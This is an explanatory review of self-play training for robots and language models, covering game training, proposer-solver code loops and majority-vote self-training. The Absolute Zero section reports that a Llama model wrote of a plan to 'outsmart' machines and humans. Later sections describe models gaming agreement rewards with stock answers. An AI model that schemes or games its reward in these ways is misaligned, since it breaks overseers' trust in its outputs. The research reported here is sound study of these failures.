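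Skild is describing its own product, and it published a video rather than an evaluation. The post omits the robot's model, the final score, the number of matches and the rate of falls. It therefore shows that the transfer worked at least once, but not how reliably it works or whether the robot plays better than earlier ones. Skild notes that robot soccer remains far below human level, so the result isn't evidence that self-play has made a physical robot better than people.

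Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) reports that the policy also went through drills based on human references before self-play, much as DeepMind's robots learned separate skills first.

The argument that human data caps a robot's skill is partly right, because training a policy only to copy people does not favor a better action that nobody demonstrated. But Ace also relies on human data, and it beats professionals because it is rewarded for good returns rather than for resembling a person. A reward for results removes the limit, and self-play is only one way to provide that reward. No published test appears to compare self-play with other reinforcement learning on a physical robot, starting from the same demonstration-trained policy.

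### Handing over a parcel

Unlike an opponent, which tries to be unpredictable, a helpful training partner can be far too predictable. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Will You Hand It Over?*, using a simulated G1 robot that takes a half-kilogram parcel from another hand. The robot and the giver trained together with a shared reward. A handover counted as a success if the robot ended up holding the parcel alone, without a drop, a hard collision with the giver's hand or much slipping.

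In two training runs, the robot succeeded 95% and 90% of the time with its own partner, a learned giver, but 31% of the time with unfamiliar scripted partners. The main cause was timing. Waiting only delayed the reward, so the learned giver always began to offer the parcel at once, and the robot learned to reach for where the parcel would be at that moment. When the researchers delayed the learned giver by one second and changed nothing else, success fell from 95% to 6% in the first run and from 87% (a re-measurement of the earlier 90%) to 34% in the second. In the first run, the robot's open hand normally met the parcel 9 cm from the point where the giver was going to offer it. With the delayed giver, the hand was already partly closed when it met the parcel, 30 cm from that point.

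Cross-play would have missed most of this problem. The robots still succeeded 96% and 80% of the time when paired with the giver from the other run. Unlike separate runs in the lever game, both runs produced the same habit, because starting immediately is the best choice for any giver that shares the reward. Training with earlier versions of the giver did not help, since they all started at the same time.

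To fix this, Khoshnazar and colleagues held the giver's hand still for a random time of up to one second at the start of each handover. The robot had no information about the length of the delay, so it had to watch for the hand to move. They continued the original training with this change and compared the result with the same amount of extra training without it. The table gives success rates for the two runs.

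| Partner | Original self-play | Extra training, no delay | Extra training, hidden delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own partner, starts at once | 95% / 87% | 98% / 92% | 96% / 93% |
| Own partner, starts one second late | 6% / 34% | 28% / 34% | 94% / 89% |
| Unfamiliar scripted partners | 31% / 31% | 35% / 41% | 81% / 80% |

The change worked equally well when the giver stopped learning, so the robot needed a less predictable partner rather than a more skilled one. It also raised success with partners that waited longer to start than any in training, from 24% to 77% in one run and from 11% to 56% in the other.

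Randomizing the partner's start delay was a precise but narrow repair, because the researchers had identified the cause before they chose what to vary. Every version of the robot failed more than 95% of the time with a partner that permanently withdrew the parcel if the robot pulled too early. No people took part, the simulator gave the robot exact positions instead of camera images, and the scripted partners' start times largely overlapped with the delays used in training. A person may hesitate, change hands or look away, and a random start delay prepares the robot for only some of that.

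### Which physical tasks have a score

Among robot tasks, sports are the most like board games, because one side's point is the other's loss and a program can detect when the ball crosses a line. Chasing, blocking and staying balanced under attack are similar. In these tasks, practice gets harder as the opponent improves, without anyone designing new exercises.

Walking across a room or picking up a part has a measurable result but no opponent. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train these skills, and an artificial opponent is useful mainly for making the task harder. Gleave and colleagues mention earlier work in which an adversary learned to push a robot or change the friction of the floor. Such an adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could always win by pushing hard enough to knock the robot over.

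A handover also has a measurable result, but its success depends on a person who wants to help and has their own habits. As in Hanabi, a copy of the trained agent is a poor substitute for an unfamiliar partner. Success also has to be defined carefully, because a simpler definition would have counted a robot that dropped the parcel and then caught it.

A score can also leave out physical effects that matter, such as damage to the robot. DeepMind's soccer robots broke the gears in their knees by running and kicking too hard. The rules of soccer don't penalize stress on the joints, so Haarnoja and colleagues had to add a penalty for it.

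Skild proposes to run self-play for much longer in a virtual construction site, factory or home. A program could check whether a wall is straight or a part is in place, but the site has no opponent trying to stop the robot from building. In a home, much of the work can't be checked this way, because whether a room is tidy depends on what the person who lives there wants.

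## Whether playing games improves a language model's general reasoning

Researchers train language models on games such as tic-tac-toe to try to improve their answers to mathematics, logic and science questions. Such an improvement would be transfer to a new task, not just to a new opponent. Games are convenient because a program can generate any number of positions and determine who won, so nobody has to write problems or check answers. Several studies since 2025 report large gains, but not all of these gains come from self-play.

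### How a win changes the model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three zero-sum games. These were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of only three cards, and a trading game in which the players value wood and gold differently. One model plays both sides:

1. A program describes the position in words and tells the model which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The program carries out the move and gives the new position to the other player.
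3. When the game ends, the program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. There is no reward before that.
4. Training makes what the winner wrote more likely and what the loser wrote less likely. The size of the change depends on the result minus the average result for that player's role in that game.

Because a win reinforces the winner's reasoning as well as the moves, it could encourage habits that are useful elsewhere.

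Subtracting each role's average result in the last step corrects for advantages such as moving first. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts for 0.7 when the model moves first and 1.3 when it moves second. Without separate averages for the two roles, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

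### What three small games taught

Liu and colleagues used six mathematics tests, a graduate-level science test and a broad knowledge test. They compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
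| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave every model its highest average, but the gain ranged from 10.5 points to 1.4. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, raised the first model to 43.4 on its own, which was nearly all of that model's improvement.

Liu and colleagues think the models learned general habits of reasoning, and they used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in the models' writing. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems call for it. These counts show that the same habits appear in both games and mathematics, but not that the habits caused the higher scores.

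The choice of opponent also affected the results. Performance collapsed when the model trained against random moves. When it trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving earlier than with self-play. In self-play, the opponent remains a challenge because it is a copy of the model and improves at the same rate. The self-play model won 50–52% of its games throughout.

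### Cooperative games and fixed opponents

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative game, Hanabi. It trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. The model trained on all three games also improved at larger games it had not practised, by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em, another simplified poker game, and by 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi.

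They then gave the models seven mathematics and question-answering tests. The models worked alone, in a debate between copies, or in a cooperative team.

| Setting | Before game training | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Cooperative team | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL helped most when the model had to work with or against other copies of itself, which is closer to its training. Most of its two-point gain when working alone came from one test, AQuA, where its score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. The original model scored 80.7 on the same test in a debate, so the low score of 39.8 may have reflected how it presented its answers rather than whether it could solve the problems. The largest gain that Yuan and colleagues highlight, ten points on a competition mathematics test in the cooperative setting, amounts to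 three more correct answers out of 30.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models against fixed expert opponents. The tic-tac-toe model did better at tic-tac-toe than its self-play counterpart, scoring 88.0 compared with 75.3 when it moved first. But it did worse at Connect Four, which neither model had practised, scoring 20.4 compared with 30.7. A model trained against a fixed Kuhn poker opponent scored zero in every other game. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, although it looks more like a complete breakdown. They made this comparison only on games, so the evidence that a fixed opponent also limits gains in mathematics comes from SPIRAL.

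However, games can provide a varied challenge without self-play. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games without self-play. The trained model scored 63.5% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, and beat versions of the same model trained on mathematics or code. So at least some of the benefit can come from the games themselves.

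### Separating self-play from imitation

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to estimate how much self-play adds. The researchers had language models write new zero-sum games for training. The generated code could define legal moves and winning positions, but could not alter the code that assigns rewards. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game where the two versions produced different results. They added 26 new games to the three from SPIRAL, and made 336 variants by changing the rules, the board size or the way the program describes a position.

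Training had two stages. Qwen3-32B, the teacher, first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by self-play. The teacher did not learn from its games, so the first stage was imitation learning, even though the examples came from self-play.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other copies of the smaller model on the same amount of text from the same teacher. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Base over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations:

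| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Teacher's moves in the new games, without reasoning | 28.8 |
| Teacher's reasoning and moves in the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Teacher's reasoning on problems without games | 60.8 |
| Teacher's reasoning and moves in the full set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by the smaller model's own self-play | 64.9 |

The whole process added 19.4 points, of which 17.0 (88%) came from imitation and 2.4 (12%) from self-play. Imitating the same teacher's work on ordinary reasoning problems added 15.3 points, so most of the gain from imitation was not due to games. Using games instead of those problems added another 1.7. Imitating the moves alone was harmful, so the benefit came from the teacher's written reasoning.

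The game data had a practical advantage because it needed no human answers. The data without games came from eight collections of problems with known answers, and 43% of it was competition mathematics. The model trained on games still scored higher in mathematics, 45.7 to 40.6.

Self-play added little for the other models too:

| Model | Before | After imitating non-game reasoning | After imitating game play | After self-play | Self-play's share of the game-based gain |
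|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 14% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 16% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 3% |

For Mistral, ordinary reasoning data was clearly better than the games, even after self-play.

These shares depend on the order of training. In SPIRAL, self-play added 10.5 points to Qwen3-4B-Base without any imitation training beforehand. In Li's experiment, self-play on the same three games added only 1.9 points after imitation. The two studies used different tests, but the contrast suggests that the model had already learned from imitation much of what it would have learned from self-play. Self-play's small gain also depended on the learning rule. Li and colleagues used a rule that better estimates the average result by combining recent games of the same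 kind with results from the whole collection. With SPIRAL's rule, self-play on the whole collection added only 0.2 points to the smallest model, and two of the other models got slightly worse.

A language model can also benefit from another program's self-play. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used self-play and search to train specialised board-game programs that played better than the language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They then turned the programs' choices, the alternatives and the likely replies into written explanations. Qwen3-4B-Base learned by imitating these explanations, without playing the games itself, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

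### More kinds of game

Li and colleagues also varied the number of game families (a family is one game with all its variants). With the amount of data fixed, the average rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain was from four to eight. Adding more recorded games from the same 29 families helped only up to about 1,000 records. A greater variety of kitchens similarly helped Overcooked agents work with new partners. But Li and colleagues measured the effect of variety after the imitation stage, so their result does not show that self-play itself transfers better with more game families.

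Compared with the three SPIRAL games, the new games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average by 6.1 points but slightly lowered its averages for logic and keeping track of changes. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up the values of a hand. Some of this model's improvement may therefore come from practising arithmetic that the tests also require, rather than from better general reasoning. However, the other three models gained in every area, and none gained most in mathematics.

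### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A model can win a hand of Kuhn poker by working out the expected value of each choice, or by remembering that the king usually wins. The second approach doesn't help with algebra, but both earn the same reward of +1. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin et al., 2026) argues that a reward based only on winning therefore teaches tricks specific to a game.

Their remedy is to have GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games. If *A* is SPIRAL's training signal, the new signal is

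*A*φ + 0.2ψ.

The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would apply outside the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops, adapts and stays consistent over several turns. For example, if *A* is 1 after a win, the signal is 1.2 with the best scores and −0.2 with the worst. The negative signal means that training discourages the reasoning even though it led to a win.

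When the model loses a game, the multiplication keeps the full penalty for general reasoning but removes the first term's penalty for a game-specific trick. So φ mainly determines which games the model learns from, and only ψ rewards good reasoning directly.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this method and reran SPIRAL for comparison. Across nine tests, including one of programming, the average score was 36.9 before training, 41.9 with SPIRAL, 44.9 with φ alone and 47.2 with both scores. This supports the objection, though some tests are very small. On one competition test, a rise from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers.

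The rerun also raises doubts about the size of SPIRAL's original gain. On the eight tests that both studies used, SPIRAL's training on wins and losses in games still improved the model, but by 4.4 points in the rerun, compared with 10.5 in the original paper. The model did not improve on one competition test and got worse on another. Feng and colleagues used the official code, but the results may have been sensitive to the hardware, the length of training or the way they ran the tests.

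With this remedy, the training signal depends partly on GPT-4's ratings of the reasoning, which gives up one advantage of a closed game. Two other language models gave about 200 games scores broadly similar to GPT-4's, so the ratings are less likely to reflect a bias specific to GPT-4. But a model could still learn to write in a style that all three rate highly.

### Would almost any training have helped?

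Further training might raise a model's scores by bringing out skills it already has but seldom uses, whatever the training rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1 points. Random rewards generally did not help Llama and OLMo models, and some got worse.

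Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Shao and colleagues argue that the learning rule favours what the model already tends to do because it limits how far each update can change the model. But if both accuracy rates had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about eight points, so writing code more often cannot be the whole explanation.

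Others suspected that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards encourage Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers.

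*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It notes that researchers had found contamination in the test sets but not in the training problems, and argues that the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler possibility that some studies may have measured the starting model badly. They suggest that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

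In the latest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) emphasise what the model learned before. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with published training stages. One was from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after training on more specialised material began. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs. With answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Neither memorised problems nor better answers can fully explain this gap, because the problems were new and both versions learned from the same answers. Individual runs varied greatly, so random rewards are an unreliable way to train a model, even one with hidden abilities.

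This explanation fits several results from the game studies. Self-play added 8.0 points to Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematical text, but only 2.0 to an ordinary Llama model. It also added little to models that had already learned to reason, which is expected if earlier training had brought out most of the available skill. But those models also had less room for easy improvement, which could also explain the small gains.

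Liu and colleagues argue against the explanation because games against a random opponent did not help. This test is weaker than it sounds, since the reward still depended on who won. Two other results are better evidence that the content of the training matters. Liu and colleagues found that self-play outperforms a fixed opponent, and in GameSmith, different data from the same teacher produced different results. None of these game studies appears to have tried the most direct test, which would keep the same self-play games but choose the winner of each one at random before training. If mathematics scores rose just as much, the result of the game could not be what taught the model to reason.

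## Language models that set and mark their own code problems

Computer code is another source of training problems that a program can check. A language model can write any number of small programs, and a code interpreter can run each one to determine what it does. In this form of self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them, and a single language model often plays both roles. The interpreter is the verifier, a program outside the model that checks whether an answer is correct.

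### The proposer and solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models in this way without any human-written problems. Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever one is missing. Training repeats these steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one, usually a new program with an input.
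2. The interpreter runs the program twice. The system rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. When it writes a program, it sees half the examples, and the interpreter tests the program on all of them.
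4. Each correct answer earns the solver 1 point. A wrong answer costs half a point, and one in the wrong format costs a full point.
5. If *s* is the share of correct attempts, the proposer earns 1 − *s*. It earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles at once.

Suppose the program multiplies each number in a list by its position and adds up the results, and the input is 4, 0, 3. The output is 4 + 0 + 9 = 13. If two of eight attempts give 13, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.25 with six correct attempts and 0.875 with one.

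The highest rewards therefore go to problems that the solver can only just solve. Noam Brown's product of two 30-digit numbers would earn nothing here if the solver never got it right. A slightly shorter multiplication that the solver gets right once in eight attempts would earn 0.875, even though it teaches very little about programming.

### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on code and mathematics problems written by people. The table compares two seven-billion-parameter models with two that other researchers trained on human-written problems.

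| Model | Human-written training problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5, after Absolute Zero | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in code | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

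The trained Coder model had the highest overall score in the comparison, although some models trained on mathematics did better in that subject. The two models that set their own problems practised only on code, so their improvement in mathematics, 10.9 points for one and 15.2 for the other, is transfer to a new task. Models trained on human-written code problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

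Some of this improvement may be specific to Qwen models, which can improve a lot at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points overall from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written problems. During training it also wrote about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

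Training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 points of the 7.0-point gain made by the first model in the table. That model still scored 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the same model for problems. Variety mattered more, as the score fell to 43.8 when the proposer could not see earlier problems and to 43.3 when the solver only predicted outputs.

### Rewarding useful problems

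A model can learn very different things from two problems with the same solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a new problem would help with a chosen set of reference problems.

The estimate uses gradients. A gradient shows how a model's error on a problem would change with each of its parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Let *g* be the gradient for the new problem's solution and *h* the average gradient for the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the error on the reference problems by about

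η (*g* · *h*).

This product also grows with the length of *g*, so a problem could score well just by having a large gradient. The reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, *g* · *h* / (‖*g*‖ ‖*h*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two parameters and *h* = (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) has a product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A problem with gradient (0.8, 0.6) gets a higher reward because its cosine is 0.8, although its product is also only 0.8.

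The coding experiment used 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions as its reference set. The proposer never saw them and the solver never trained on them. Training started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and followed Absolute Zero except for the proposer's reward.

| Training | Code | Mathematics | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 1 |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 | 3 |
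| Solver, and proposer rewarded for alignment with the reference problems | 58.4 | 50.4 | 3 |

Training the proposer on difficulty raised the code score but not the mathematics score, while aiming at the reference problems raised both. Aiming for difficult code evidently does not produce the code problems that best improve mathematics.

Alignment's advantage is fairly clear in code but less certain in mathematics, where its three runs varied by several points. Computing the gradients also increased the compute for each run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, alignment was ahead by only 1.0 point in code and 0.7 in mathematics. Alignment also depends on human solutions, though only 32.

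A more direct method, SOAR, trains a temporary copy of the solver on each group of new problems and measures how much it improves. *CompassPlay* includes one run of a reimplementation, which took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended with lower scores than the untrained model in both subjects.

### When checking is easier than producing

These systems can learn from their own attempts because the interpreter checks which ones succeeded. Researchers say a problem has a generation–verification gap when an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

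In Absolute Zero's input-finding problems, an answer can be harder to find than to check. In one, the solver had to find a list of numbers and a target for which a program would return 1. It tried several lists before finding one that worked. The proposer had used a different input, but running the program once was enough to confirm the solver's answer.

Checking a predicted output takes as much computation as finding it, because the check runs the program, which produces the answer. Such problems are useful for training only because following a program step by step is hard for a language model and easy for an interpreter. When the solver has to write a program instead, checking is easy but incomplete, since the program can pass every test and still fail on another input.

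Proof checkers provide a similar test for formal mathematics, but most questions have no such test. To judge an explanation of what caused a war, for example, a reader needs to know nearly as much as the person who wrote it.

### Controlling which problems enter training

Absolute Zero uses the interpreter both to reject faulty problems and to mark answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the two uses separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their outputs.

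The first use is as a data gate, which filters the self-written problems the model may train on. With the gate on, a program had to run without errors and give the same output twice to enter the training pool. With it off, any proposal in a readable format could enter.

Pu and colleagues also compared two rewards for the solver. The grounded reward depended on something outside the model, the interpreter's output. The self-consistency reward depended only on agreement among the model's own answers. The solver answered each problem 16 times, and each answer's self-consistency reward was the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 answers were 7 and four were 9, each 7 received 0.75 and each 9 received 0.25, even if 9 was correct.

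The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate in both versions. To calculate the solve rate, the grounded version compared the answers with the interpreter's output, while the other version compared them with the output the proposer had supplied.

They ran seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a toy language with 15 operations, where every valid program produces a single whole number. The table shows the share of test problems each model got right.

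| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
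| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate on, and training collapsed in every run without it. Separate tests of finding inputs and writing code gave the same result. One of the successful runs used no true outputs in either reward. It reached 0.67 with a gate that indicated only that a problem had a definite answer, not what the answer was.

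A model rewarded for agreement among its attempts can earn the most by giving the same answer every time. On a clear problem, the attempts may go wrong at different steps and end in different answers. An ambiguous problem has no correct line of reasoning, so once the solver has a stock answer, nothing in the problem leads the attempts away from it. Pu and colleagues found that faulty problems then earned more reward than good ones. In the runs without a gate, the agreement reward was near its maximum and true accuracy was near zero within about 200 steps.

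Solvers rewarded for true outputs collapsed in Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like the order in which Python stored a set of words. That order can change between runs, so the interpreter might mark a sensible answer wrong. The toy language has no such programs, so the marks stayed accurate without a gate and these solvers remained near their starting level of 0.53. The toy test had only 150 problems, so the small gains with the gate on could be chance, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be.

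When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed sooner with a grounded proposer (one with access to the truth) than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues explain that a grounded proposer writes clear, well-structured programs, so the solver's answers come to agree more quickly. The reward then reinforces agreement whether or not the answers are correct. This could be consistent with the high rewards on ambiguous problems if clear problems speed up the initial convergence and ambiguous ones earn the most afterwards. Both Python runs ended near zero, so grounding affected only the speed of the collapse. In the toy language, the run with a grounded proposer finished with the higher score.

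### A small leak

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, in the version where neither reward depended on true outputs. When 5% were admitted, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed, at 0.668 instead of 0.674. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% were admitted, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. The average over a broader mix of tests did not show this collapse, since at 40% it was still slightly above its starting level.

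Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps before the 5% leak began. By step 500, its accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for a run with a strict gate throughout. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the start, which differences between individual runs may partly explain. Neither result suggests that admitting a few bad problems is useful.

Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. It made rapid progress for about 160 steps, then learned more slowly from old problems before it plateaued. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool.

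### Training on the majority vote

Without a verifier, a model can treat its own most common answer as the correct one. This works when that answer is more accurate than a single attempt. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent attempts is right 65% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B human-written mathematics problems without their answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned 1 point for each answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, it did about as well on new problems as a model trained with the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps. It eventually wrote near-random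 text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned full points because the answers matched each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a turning wheel. It received the full reward because all its other attempts ended in 0 too.

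*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this reward makes the model certain to give its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. As attempts become more alike, the vote also loses the advantage over a single attempt that made it useful.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. They could tell when to stop training by checking a small set of problems with known answers. Training on the easiest third of the hard set prevented collapse for three full passes through the data. Taking all the votes from the original model, rather than from the model being trained, also kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.

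### Why wrong votes can still teach

Such training can work even when many votes are wrong, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each update combines the gradients from many problems, and with batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the errors on different problems are unrelated, their effects largely cancel out, while the correct votes push the model in a common direction.

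They tested this by reversing correct and incorrect marks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they reversed 20% of the marks at random, the expected update pointed in the same direction as one from true marks, with a cosine of about 1. When they instead reversed the marks on the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29 at 20% and was negative at about 31%, where training would have pushed the model the wrong way.

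The votes of all five models they examined had scattered errors. But in 20-step runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, true answers still led to a better model. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test, taking the most common of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers. These runs also ended before the kind of collapse that Shafayat's team observed. A stock answer of 0 to every question is a shared error, so it does not cancel out. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that consensus provides no independent guarantee of correctness.

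### When the model also writes the questions

The risk of shared errors increases when a model both writes the problems and votes on the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a language model, a proposer and a solver, on mathematics questions without a verifier. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½| minus a penalty for repetition, where *p* is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when five of the ten match. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven match, with the most common answer as the label.

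This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 6.5 points across seven mathematics tests. R-Zero also scored one to four points higher in mathematics than Absolute Zero on each of four base models, though it had the advantage of practising mathematics rather than code. But the share of labels that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. All the models that Huang and colleagues trained for longer eventually got worse, the smallest after one round and the largest after three. When one model played both roles, the decline began after the first round.

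Harder questions explain some of the fall in label accuracy, but not all of the decline in performance. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving at 49%. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) checked labels against human-verified answers and found a similar fall, from 83% to 65% over five rounds. Keeping a memory of past errors raised the final figure to 72%.

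Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that many of R-Zero's questions had contradictory conditions or lacked necessary information. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were valid, although R-Zero's designers had expected the filter to remove poor questions. A solver's answers can be evenly split because a question is hard or because it makes no sense, and neither the filter nor the proposer's reward distinguishes between these causes.

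To test whether the invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One was the original, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, had repaired the 507 invalid questions. The model averaged 46.2 in mathematics before training, 46.5 after training on the original set, and 49.9 after training on the repaired set.

The questions had also become repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions, so it treated the most common type as 22 different types.

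Li and colleagues therefore taught the solver to reject invalid questions before self-play began, and used a frozen copy of the original model to identify repeated question types. After ten rounds, their model scored 51.9 in mathematics, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6. The self-play loop used no verifier or outside model, but the solver had learned to recognise invalid questions from labels that GPT-5.6-Sol provided.

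## Theorem provers that write their own practice problems

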